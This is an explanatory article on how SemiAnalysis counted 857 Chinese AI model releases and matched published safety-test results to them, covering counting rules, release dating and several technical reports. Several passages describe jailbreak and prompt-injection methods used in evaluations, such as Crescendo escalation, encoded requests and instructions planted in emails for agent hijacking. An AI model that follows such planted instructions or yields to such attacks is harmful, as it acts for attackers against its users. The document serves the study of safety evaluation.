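# How SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese AI model releases and matched safety results to them

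## What SemiAnalysis reported and the terms needed to read it

On 8 October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of how often China's leading AI developers publish safety-test results. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The result was available at or before launch for only nine models, or 1.1%. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story of 9 October, reports that the researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, though the companies could have tested in private.

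The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. The first four are large internet businesses with well-known model lines, which the lecture slides *LLM History Series* list as Qwen (Alibaba), Doubao (ByteDance), Hunyuan (Tencent) and Ernie (Baidu). The other five are younger companies that specialise in AI. Zhipu's models are called GLM and come up often in the debates of 2026.

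SemiAnalysis matched a safety result to 31 of the 857 releases and found no safety disclosure for 813. By elimination, the other 13 had some safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis did not accept as a result for that particular model. The total without a matched result is therefore 826. The Russian outlet 3DNews gives the share of releases with a matched result as 6.3%, which is a misprint, since 31 divided by 857 is 3.6%.

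Much of the finer detail comes from press accounts in Russian. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the security news site SecurityLab, breaks down the nine at-launch results. It also reports that 93% of releases of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, had no published test results, compared with 94.9% of all 857 releases. By these figures, reasoning models were slightly better documented than average, although Antipov cites the 93% in calling them the most noticeable gap.

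### The argument and the dispute around it

SemiAnalysis argues that Beijing's binding rules govern applications and their effects on users, but do not require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to assess the risks of those models' capabilities or to publish such assessments. Safety policy in China therefore constrains services already in operation more than it constrains the pace at which companies develop and release frontier models. The count seems to serve as evidence of what developers publish voluntarily.

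The firm also compares Chinese developers with American ones. ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's version of the Reuters story, reports the firm's claim that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier model with public tests covering cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such reports. This comparison covers only the practices of leading developers. The 857 releases are all Chinese, and the press accounts give no American percentage calculated in the same way.

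The report's web address contains the words "Beijing will not pace the frontier", a retort to the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In that essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, had called on governments to slow the development of increasingly powerful models. The quarrel was a month old when the report appeared. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates its start to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Mok adds that earlier incidents had contributed to it, above all the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

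Amodei's plan had a place for China, though a late one. As Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, sets it out, the plan begins with independent evaluators inside AI companies, goes on to regulation and then to coordination among democratic states, and ends with global agreements that include China on testing, dangerous applications and the pace of development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering". President Trump, from the other side, denounced attempts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down, as SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out. (SCSP is the Special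 Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation.)

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, lays out the argument that made China's conduct important to this debate. America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. SemiAnalysis was supplying evidence for the claim that China won't slow down. Two days earlier, Salib (2026) had taken a less fatalistic view of that claim in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

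A disclosure rate probably gives little support to that third step, since a company could publish nothing and still agree to slow down, or publish everything and still race. The count bears more directly on the narrower question of whether outsiders can see what Chinese developers know about the risks of their own models.

Carr objects to portraying China as the holdout on AI governance arrangements that the United States has yet to set up. Carr says China already has an extensive system of AI rules, assessment, filing, technical standards and government oversight. *LLM History Series* mentions one part of it, the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require a safety review before a consumer-facing model goes into service. Carr and SemiAnalysis can both be right, because a state can regulate chatbots and their content closely and still let developers decide whether to test a frontier model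 for risks such as helping someone attack a power grid, and whether to disclose the results.

People were complaining about Chinese safety testing before October. In June, Zhipu's new model GLM-5.2 had drawn attention for matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) discussed that progress alongside industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, had already alleged that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it published the weights of its V3.2 model, and that none of the leading Chinese companies had a published safety policy. These complaints were about particular models and companies. SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese model releases and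 matched safety results to them, so that the results could be expressed as a share of releases.

SemiAnalysis also sells research, and it often writes about rivalry between the United States and China. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote for its paying subscribers about Chinese chip production and American export controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, also for subscribers, cited the firm's own data to say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and announced that "The Intelligence War has begun". A business with that readership gains from a striking number about Chinese AI. This doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a reason to want the counting rules published, because a preference could affect the rules for what to list and what to accept even if nobody miscounted.

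### Releases, families, variants and snapshots

A model here is a trained neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. A developer releases a model by letting other people use it, either by posting the weights for anyone to download or by keeping them and offering access through an app or a paid connection for programmers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories post the weights. Other people can then modify them, and by March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The 857 releases include only the developers' own. Each is one entry in the SemiAnalysis dataset, a named model dated by its first appearance.

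Developers usually release models in families. A family is a group of models that share a name and a generation, and its members are called variants. Their names usually show how they differ. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists Qwen1.5 Chat 72B and Qwen1.5 Chat 110B in its survey *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). Both belong to the Qwen1.5 family, and "72B" and "110B" are their sizes in billions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights).

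"Chat" marks a stage of training. A developer first trains a base model, which only continues text, and then trains it further to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during this later training, so a chat variant's refusal score is a poor predictor of the base variant's, even though the two share a name, a size and most of their training. Developers also tune variants for particular purposes, such as programming or reading images.

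A snapshot is an update that keeps the old name and adds a date. The same survey lists DeepSeek's R1 twice, once for January 2025 and once as "0528", for the version of 28 May. Casual users know both as R1, but the two have different weights, so testers can't assume that the January version's results on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse) hold for the May version.

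The percentage of releases with a safety result depends on how releases are counted and how results are matched to them. Suppose a developer releases a model family in eight sizes and reports one jailbreak test, on the largest. The rate is one in eight if each size counts as a release, but 100% if the whole family counts as one. Matching means deciding which entry or entries a published test belongs to, and that decision can also change the rate without any change in what the developer did.

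### Where developers publish results

Developers who publish test results tend to do so in a technical report, a model card or a system card. A technical report is a paper that explains how the developer designed and trained a model, or often a whole family of models, and lists scores on standard tests. A model card is shorter. For a model with downloadable weights, it is usually the page that accompanies the files, and it gives the model's purpose, its licence, instructions for running it and perhaps some scores. Several American developers publish a longer document, which they call a system card, around launch. It covers the model and its safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and normally devotes a good part of its length to safety testing.

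These labels are used loosely. Some technical reports have a chapter of safety results and others have none, and a model card can range from a few lines to nearly a full report. The type of document therefore doesn't show whether it includes a safety result. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, so a statement that the developer trained its model to be safe didn't count.

### Two kinds of test

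A behavioural safety test measures what a model does when someone asks it for something harmful. In the simplest version, the tester sends a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. A model that refused every request would get full marks on such a test, so the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when testers use common adversarial techniques. Tests for toxic language or leaks of private information are broadly the same kind of test.

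Agent hijacking is similar, but the harmful instruction comes from an attacker instead of the user. The attacker hides it in material that the model reads while working, and the tester records whether the model carries it out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran this test on GLM-5.2 with four malicious tasks planted in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, task and channel, it chose from 31 publicly known attacks the one that worked best on one set of scenarios. It then measured that attack's success rate on a separate set, so that the score would reflect an attacker who had prepared. CAISI's assessment separates the developer's self-reported results from its own, and Zhipu, the developer, had reported no results on agent security.

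A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do to help someone who wants to cause serious harm, whether or not it would normally refuse. The evaluator might test how far the model gets in breaking into a practice computer network, or in solving the kind of laboratory problem that would delay a person trying to make a biological weapon. Evaluators often switch off the model's refusals or train them away first, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

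A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A small, weak model that answers everything fails a refusal test but gives an attacker little help. A strong model may refuse almost every harmful request and still be capable of giving an attacker substantial help. The second case is more worrying when the weights are public, because anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing without removing that capability. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so a good refusal score is less reassuring for their strongest models than for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

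SemiAnalysis accepted both kinds of result, so a toxicity score and a biological-weapons evaluation each count once towards the 31. Antipov reports that only four of the nine results available at launch described behavioural safety. Only three documents included tests of a model's capacity for cyberattacks or of biological risks, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of that sort.

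## How the 857 releases were listed, sorted and dated

SemiAnalysis calculated every overall percentage it reported out of 857 releases, so a rule that adds or drops models changes all of them. The firm covered nine companies from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It listed each named model with the date it first appeared, and classed 741 entries as products and 116 as research. Antipov and China Economic Review both give the companies and the period, but neither explains where SemiAnalysis looked for models, how it told a product from a research release, or what it counted as a first appearance.

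Most of the 857 entries probably date from 2023 or later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun did not exist until 2023, so they have no entries for the first two years of the period, and the other companies probably released models more slowly in those years too. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a survey of Chinese open-weight language models from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes the rush that followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

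The count also depends on where SemiAnalysis searched. Hugging Face gives each downloadable model its own page, so a search there finds small variants that got no press coverage, but it misses models that a company offers only through its own app or paid API. Company announcements cover those models but tend to leave out small variants. SemiAnalysis would have needed both kinds of source to cover ByteDance's Doubao, which people mostly know as an app, and every size of Qwen.

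### Releases by company

| Developer | Releases | Share of the 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 27.8% |
| Tencent | 133 | 15.5% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 14.0% |
| Baidu | 49 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun together | 317 | 37.0% |

SemiAnalysis warns against reading these totals as a ranking. Companies name and count their variants differently, and Alibaba's total includes every size and snapshot of Qwen.

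Ranking the companies by number of entries would be misleading. Baidu was publishing Ernie language models before 2021, yet it has about a fifth as many entries as Alibaba. It also has fewer than the five start-ups' average of about 63, although three of those start-ups are only a few years old.

Part of the gap probably comes from how openly companies release their models. Baidu kept its flagship Ernie chat models closed until the middle of 2025. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can improve it without announcing the change or disclosing the model's size, but a company that posts weights has to name every set of files. Open publishers therefore get more entries for the same amount of work, and each entry needs its own safety result.

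### What made something a separate entry

SemiAnalysis counted named models, and developers choose the names. In September 2025 Moonshot updated Kimi K2, which it had released in July, and called the new version Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about new models, considered the update incremental and noticed people online calling it "Kimi K-2.1". That name would plainly have made it a new model, but the name Moonshot chose makes it a snapshot, and a stricter counter might have counted it as part of the July entry.

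There is a decent case for listing such updates separately, because a safety test of the July weights would not have covered the changes in the September version. That version could take in 256,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), twice as many as its predecessor, and it scored a little higher on coding benchmarks.

The same is sometimes true of sizes. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-VL models, which read images as well as text, in three sizes in January 2025 and added a 32B version later. Willison relays Alibaba's claim that the 32B version matched human preferences more closely than the earlier models and was better at mathematical reasoning. If that's right, it differed from the others in training as well as size, and a refusal score for the 72B version would not be a reliable estimate of how often the 32B version refuses.

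The case for separate entries is weaker when a developer releases many sizes on one day, all trained with the same recipe, because the number of entries then mostly reflects how many sizes the developer chose to offer.

Some entries also build on another company's model. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it posted eight models: R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero, and six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. DeepSeek built four of the smaller models on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. All eight carry DeepSeek's name, so a list of named models by company would presumably put them all under DeepSeek, although most users would say that it released one model that day.

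### One Qwen generation, counted four ways

Qwen3 shows how much the total depends on what counts as one release. Alibaba released it in eight sizes in late April 2025. Six were ordinary ("dense") models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, with 30 and 235 billion, were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

All eight models came in a version trained to follow instructions. Alibaba also posted the base model for all but the 32B and the 235B. In July and August it added dated snapshots of the 4B, 30B and 235B models. Each snapshot came in two versions, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that answers directly.

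| What counts as one release | Entries for Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| The whole family | 1 |
| Each size | 8 |
| Each size at each training stage | 14 |
| Each size at each training stage, plus each dated snapshot | 20 |

SemiAnalysis says that Alibaba's total includes every size and snapshot, so the counts of 1 and 8 for Qwen3 can't be right. It's unclear from that remark whether base models get separate entries. Qwen3 yields 20 entries if they do and 14 (eight sizes and six snapshots) if they don't.

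The snapshots also show how an engineering decision can add entries. Each April model used one set of weights and could switch between reasoning and answering directly. Alibaba then decided to train the two behaviours separately, so each size it updated after that yielded two models instead of one.

The count of 20 covers only the general language models. Alibaba also published compressed copies of many of them, which need less memory and have their own pages on Hugging Face. In June 2025 it released six Qwen3 models for search. Three turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, and three sort search results by relevance. With the Qwen3 models for programming and images included, this one generation could account for a sizeable part of Alibaba's 238.

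### Products and research

Of the 857 releases, 741 (86.5%) are product models and 116 (13.5%) are research models. SemiAnalysis classed a model as a product if its developer offered it for use and as research if it was released for research. The distinction is reasonable, since people expect more safety documentation for a chatbot with millions of users than for an experiment that accompanies a paper. But it is hard to apply to models with downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads one can use it.

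Sorting releases into products and research models by licence can separate models that came out together and do much the same things. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5, including the 7B, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use, but put the 3B under a research licence that forbids it. The 7B would therefore count as a product and the 3B as a research model.

Sorting releases by the developer's own description can be just as awkward. Alibaba called QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model from November 2024, an experimental research model. Artificial Analysis says China overtook the United States in open-weight language models with that release, which scored higher than Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Alibaba's label would class the world's strongest open-weight model at the time as research, even though developers anywhere could build on it the day it was released.

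If every model that is practical to use counted as a product, nearly all of them would be products. Willison, for example, ran the 32B vision model on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory and had room left for a browser and a code editor. SemiAnalysis labelled only 116 models as research, so it seems to have used that label sparingly, but we can't tell from the total alone which test it applied.

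### Which day counts as the first appearance

A model can have several plausible release dates. Baidu announced in February 2025 that Ernie 4.5 was coming, made it available through its chatbot and to business customers on 16 March, and released the weights on 30 June. "First appearance" could mean any of these dates, although February is the least natural reading because nobody outside Baidu could use the model then.

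The choice between March and June matters more. If Baidu had published a safety evaluation with the weights, the evaluation would have been on time by the June date and 106 days late by the March one. March fits the literal wording of the rule better, and it suits a model that people use through an app. June matters more to someone worried about misuse of the weights, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall weights that others have copied. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 raises the same problem.

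Ernie 4.5 also shows how listing and dating affect each other. Baidu put the model into its chatbot in March under one public name. In June it posted ten variants, from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, each with its own longer name. Counting every name separately would add ten entries dated 30 June to the one from March. One could instead treat the variant closest to the chatbot's model as the same model and give it the March date. Ten entries would be about a fifth of Baidu's total of 49, so the decision would noticeably affect the company's figures.

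Previews cause a similar problem. Alibaba released QwQ 32B Preview in November 2024 and the finished QwQ 32B in March 2025. These could be counted as two models with separate release dates or as one model released in November 2024. If they are counted as one, any test of the finished version came months after launch.

Dates in model names are not reliable release dates. The Qwen3 snapshots all carry the number 2507, for July 2025, but Alibaba did not release the 4B pair until early August.

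### How other tallies count

Other trackers of Chinese AI use different units, and most report much smaller numbers. Nikkei Asia counted 16 new Chinese models in September 2026. SemiAnalysis's list covers only nine companies and averages between 12 and 13 entries a month over the whole period. If most entries date from 2023 or later, the recent pace must be well above that average. Qwen3 would have added 14 entries on its first day if base models count. Nikkei was presumably counting launches, or something much closer to model families than to variants.

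Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps a database of notable models. A model can qualify, for example, by advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or reaching many users. These criteria exclude most small variants, so the database is poorly suited to checking whether a developer documents everything it releases, though it would suit a study of what developers disclose about their most consequential models.

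The Artificial Analysis survey is closer to SemiAnalysis in its unit, since it plots different sizes and dated versions as separate points. But its chart compares scores on an index of language-model ability, so it cannot show a variant without a measured or estimated score.

The newsletter Interconnects counts both laboratories and individual releases. Its *China's top 19 open model labs*, from the summer of 2025, ranks laboratories by the quality and quantity of their open releases and lists each one once, however much it releases. Its regular log of open releases lists individual "artifacts" and records which base model each one came from. According to Interconnects, Llama dominated that log at first and Qwen later took over its role. Unlike SemiAnalysis, the log also includes models that companies outside the nine have built on Qwen.

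None of these tallies can be used to check the figure of 857. Checking it would require rebuilding the list entry by entry from the nine companies' model pages and announcements.

### What the list leaves out

The most obvious omission is every Chinese developer outside the nine companies. At least ten of the 19 laboratories in the Interconnects ranking are missing from the SemiAnalysis list. The list also leaves out Huawei, which makes the Pangu models, and 01.AI, whose Yi-Large was strong enough to appear in the Artificial Analysis survey beside models from Alibaba and OpenAI. A list of the leading companies in 2026, when used to count releases back to 2021, tends to miss companies that led for a while and then faded.

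It also misses newcomers such as the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoYo, which The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games. The nine don't show how well such companies document their models. They might do worse because they have less experience with safety testing, or better if they release only a few models and write each one up properly.

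A smaller problem is deciding which releases belong to which company. Alibaba's international commerce arm releases its own models, and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, has a separate line called Ling. The count of 238 includes all of Qwen, but to reproduce it, a reader would need to know whether it also includes models from Alibaba's other teams and affiliates.

SemiAnalysis's count may or may not include models for images, video and speech, because it could use "model" narrowly or broadly. Stanford HAI's survey covers only language models, while the Interconnects log goes well beyond text. If the 857 include speech generators, the relevant danger is voice cloning, which a list of harmful written questions would not test. Such a list suits the Qwen3 search models even less, since they don't hold conversations and have nothing to refuse, but each would still add one to the denominator if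 counted.

The list includes only released models. Closed models can be listed if customers can use them through an app or a paid API, because they have a public name and release date. Models used only by the developer's own staff are left out, even if one of them is the company's most capable system and already writes its code.

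## What counted as a safety result for a specific model

SemiAnalysis looked for a published safety result for each of the 857 releases. To count, a document had to be published by the developer, concern a named model, and contain a quantitative or substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Antipov adds that the finding had to belong to a particular version of the model.

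These conditions are fairly easy to meet. They don't require a minimum number of test questions, an outside tester, or a good score. A developer that asked its model twenty harmful questions and reported that it answered all of them would get the same credit as one that spent months on a biological-weapons evaluation. A total of only 31 is more surprising under conditions this easy than it would be under strict ones, though some of the 31 may give readers very little information.

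"Substantive" is the vaguest word in the criteria. It seems to allow findings without numbers, such as a description of which jailbreaks worked on a model and what the model then produced. But SemiAnalysis separately classified releases whose developers claimed an evaluation without giving figures, and left them out of the 31, so a result without numbers probably had little chance of counting.

A statement that a model had been trained for safety did not count as a safety result, and Zhipu's description of the safeguards on GLM-5.3 shows why. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These safeguards may work very well, but a reader can't tell from the description whether one malicious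 task in a thousand gets through or one in three. A single figure for that rate would have counted as a result.

### The four outcomes

SemiAnalysis put every release into one of four classes.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases |
|---|---|
| A published result that it could match to the model | 31 |
| A claim that the developer had evaluated the model, without figures | 10 |
| A mention of safety testing only in press or investor accounts | 3 |
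| Nothing | 813 |
| **Total** | **857** |

Of the releases that didn't count, the ten with claims but no figures came closest. Their developers said they had tested the model, which goes further than saying they had trained it to be safe, and they presumably have numbers they chose not to publish. A developer could move such a release into the top row by adding a few lines of results to its model card.

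The three releases in the next row depend on accounts written for other readers. CAISI notes that Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and a listed company has to tell investors about the risks of its business. Its filings may therefore mention safety testing that its model cards leave out. A filing is arguably better evidence than a newspaper interview, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders. But a programmer who downloads a model is unlikely to read either. Accepting these accounts would also hardly have changed SemiAnalysis's total, since they cover only three releases.

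The 813 releases are harder to interpret. China Economic Review reports that the researchers found "no safety disclosure" for them, while Antipov writes that they found no public test results. These descriptions differ if a developer wrote about safety training but never claimed to have tested the outcome. Such a release doesn't belong among the 31 and doesn't quite fit among the ten, so it probably ended up among the 813. Technical reports routinely mention training a model to be harmless, so there could be many such releases, and Antipov's wording is less likely to be wrong.

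Whether a search finds safety results also depends on how thorough it is. Developers report them under various headings, including ethics, responsibility, alignment and red-teaming, and some put them in an appendix. A search for the word "safety" would miss some of them. If SemiAnalysis missed even a handful, its total of 31 would be noticeably too low.

### Which release gets the credit

Deciding which release a safety result belongs to is often harder than finding the result. Alibaba released Qwen2 in 2024 in five sizes, each as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions, which makes ten entries if base models count separately. One technical report covers all ten, but its safety table has scores for only one of Alibaba's models, the 72B instruction-following version.

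That table could count as a safety result for one, five or ten releases. The number is one if only the model that Alibaba tested counts, five if the result extends to every size that went through similar instruction training, and ten if the report counts as documentation for the whole family.

Neither Antipov nor China Economic Review reports how SemiAnalysis handled a case like this. Antipov's remark about particular versions suggests that SemiAnalysis credited only the tested model. That is also the most natural meaning of "model-specific", since the other nine models weren't tested. The case for crediting the five base models is weakest, because they haven't had the training in which models mostly learn to refuse.

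The case for crediting all five instruction-following models is better, because many readers would consider a family reasonably well documented if the developer used one recipe for every size and tested the largest. But refusal also depends on recognising a harmful request, and a model with half a billion parameters may miss one that a model with 72 billion would recognise. The developer could have checked this, since the same report gives results for both the 72B and the 7B instruction-following models on a test of whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data.

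Snapshots require the same decision. Under a strict rule, Moonshot's results for the July version of Kimi K2 do not count for the September update.

A result can also depend on whether the tester used the developer's service or ran the downloaded weights. Of the safeguards Zhipu described for GLM-5.3, only the refusal training is in the weights. The screening and monitoring run outside the model, so someone who downloads it can leave them out. A refusal score measured through Zhipu's service might therefore overstate how often the downloaded model refuses, but a list of named models would probably have only one entry for GLM-5.3.

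### Five technical reports against the criteria

Five technical reports from 2022 to 2025 show how the conditions apply to real documents. The models they cover are old, and their scores don't reflect what the same companies offer today.

The earliest is about GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters trained between May and July 2022. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested it for bias and toxicity. One bias test, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. To test toxicity, they had the model continue the openings of texts and scored how offensive the continuations were. They concluded that GLM-130B had significantly less bias and produced less toxic text than other models of about its size, such as GPT-3.

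The toxicity test meets the criteria, but the bias test alone might not have, because bias isn't listed in them. The results are easy to match to a release because the paper covers one model in one size.

It's less obvious that the developer published the paper. Of its 18 authors, 15 list only Tsinghua University and three list Zhipu, alone or alongside Tsinghua. Three of the Tsinghua authors did part of the work as interns at Zhipu. If GLM-130B is a Zhipu release, the paper should count as Zhipu's too, but someone could class the model as a university project and leave out both the model and the paper. The paper also presents these tests as "ethical studies", so a search for "safety" could easily miss them.

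*DeepSeek LLM*, the January 2024 report on DeepSeek's first general language models, qualifies more clearly. Its section on safety evaluation describes how a team of specialists classified unsafe content and wrote questions for each category. Human reviewers rated about 96% of the 67B chat model's answers to 2,400 questions as safe. DeepSeek also ran Do-Not-Answer, a public test of requests that a responsible model should decline. The model scored 97.8, slightly above ChatGPT and GPT-4.

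DeepSeek released four models with that paper, a base and a chat version in each of two sizes. The safety results cover only the larger chat model. A strict rule would leave the other three without a result, even though the paper's safety section is more thorough than those in many later papers.

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the share of three models' responses that were harmful when testers asked about four subjects in several languages.

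| Subject | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |

This short result clearly concerns harmful output and privacy, so it counts as a safety result. The authors conclude that their model performs better than GPT-4, but the gap is less than one percentage point on every subject and could reflect only a handful of responses unless the test set was large. The lead over Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, is much more convincing. The authors acknowledge that their model needs to improve, especially on pornography, where it gave a harmful response more than a fifth of the time, but add that even people find that category hard to judge.

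SemiAnalysis credits DeepSeek-V3 with a safety result at launch, which is puzzling because DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024 has no safety section and no test of how the model responds to harmful requests. The closest thing in the report is RewardBench, which tests how well V3 judges other models' answers. In RewardBench, a model is given a request and two answers and picks the better one. In the safety portion, the better answer may be a refusal of a dangerous request or a helpful reply to a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous. V3 chose correctly about 87% of the time.

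The score is somewhat relevant to safety, because DeepSeek used V3's own judgements as feedback while training it. A judge that preferred harmful answers would have pushed the model toward giving them. But a model can rate a refusal as the better answer and still comply when someone asks it directly. If SemiAnalysis credited V3 with a safety result because of this passage, it applied its criteria generously. It may have relied on another document instead.

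The testing in Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 comes closest to what most people would expect of a safety test. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates attacks on language models, to produce harmful requests on many subjects. It gave the model each request plainly and then in several disguised forms. One form encoded the request as a string of characters. Another, called Crescendo, began with innocent questions and escalated over several turns.

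In the harmful-content category, which includes hate speech and self-harm, K2 responded safely to about 98% of plain requests but only about 65% of Crescendo attacks. Encoding the requests hardly made a difference. These figures are more useful than a single refusal score because they show which kind of attack gets through. The test covered only the instruction-following version of K2, although Moonshot also released a base model.

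Moonshot ran the same attacks on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. Its report therefore contains safety results for several companies' models, but it can count only for K2 because DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't publish it.

The table below shows how much depends on matching. It assumes that base models have their own entries.

| Model or family | What the developer tested | Meets the criteria? | Entries credited if only the tested model counts | Entries credited if the whole family counts |
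|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Toxic text, bias | Yes, for toxicity | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | Harmful answers | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen2 | Harmful answers, privacy | Yes | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judging the safety of other answers | Doubtful | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **19** |

If SemiAnalysis had found all five reports and credited whole model families, those reports would account for 19 of the 31 results, leaving only 12 for everything else that nine companies published in almost six years. The total of 31 therefore fits better with a rule that credits only the tested model, though SemiAnalysis may also have missed or rejected some of these reports.

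### What the nine launch documents contained

By Antipov's count, four of nine launch documents described behavioural safety, and three documents reported tests of cyber or biological capabilities. The article doesn't specify whether those three came from the nine or from all 31.

The figure is more naturally read as three of the nine, because the surrounding sentences are about launch documents. In that case, it doesn't show how many of the later results covered cyber or biological risks. If it means three of all 31, at least 28 matched releases would never have had such a test, which would be a considerably worse finding about the companies.

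Between two and five of the nine launch documents had neither kind of test and earned credit for something else. Four documents had tests of behaviour, and three had tests of cyber or biological capabilities. If no document had both, that makes seven and leaves two. If the three were all among the four, five are left. The range also holds if the three were counted out of the 31, because at most three launch documents could then have had capability tests.

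It's unclear what that something else could be. Apart from dangerous capabilities, everything in the criteria, including toxicity and privacy, is about behaviour in the ordinary sense. SemiAnalysis may have used "behavioural safety" more narrowly, perhaps only for tests of harmful requests and refusals. A few documents might have tested a dangerous capability outside cyber and biology, such as deception. Others might have fitted the criteria only loosely, as the RewardBench score for DeepSeek-V3 does.

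The nine launch results are therefore a mixed group. Before launch, a reader could have found out whether about four models would refuse harmful requests, and could have learned something about whether at most three would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### A cyber benchmark as a selling point

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case for the criteria because Zhipu's figures on its cyber abilities served as advertising. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the launch, reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can verify such flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result.

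These scores meet the criteria as written, because the developer published them, they belong to a named model, and they measure a capability that would help an attacker. The reason for publishing them shouldn't matter much. A company trying to impress customers has a strong incentive to get the best performance it can out of its model, and a good dangerous-capability evaluation needs the same effort, because a test with less effort would underestimate the danger.

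But an evaluation is useful for safety only if someone also judges whether a score of 84.5% means that an unskilled attacker could now break into a hospital's network, and whether the safeguards are strong enough for a model that capable. The comparison with Mythos 5 helps a little, since it shows that GLM-5.3 is about as good at the task as one of Anthropic's strongest models.

Accepting every relevant benchmark would also make the criteria almost meaningless. Coding skill is useful for cyberattacks and biology knowledge is useful for making weapons, so nearly every model with a coding or science score would have a "safety result". SemiAnalysis ended up with only 31, so it must have drawn a line somewhere between ordinary benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests, and cyber benchmarks are close to that line.

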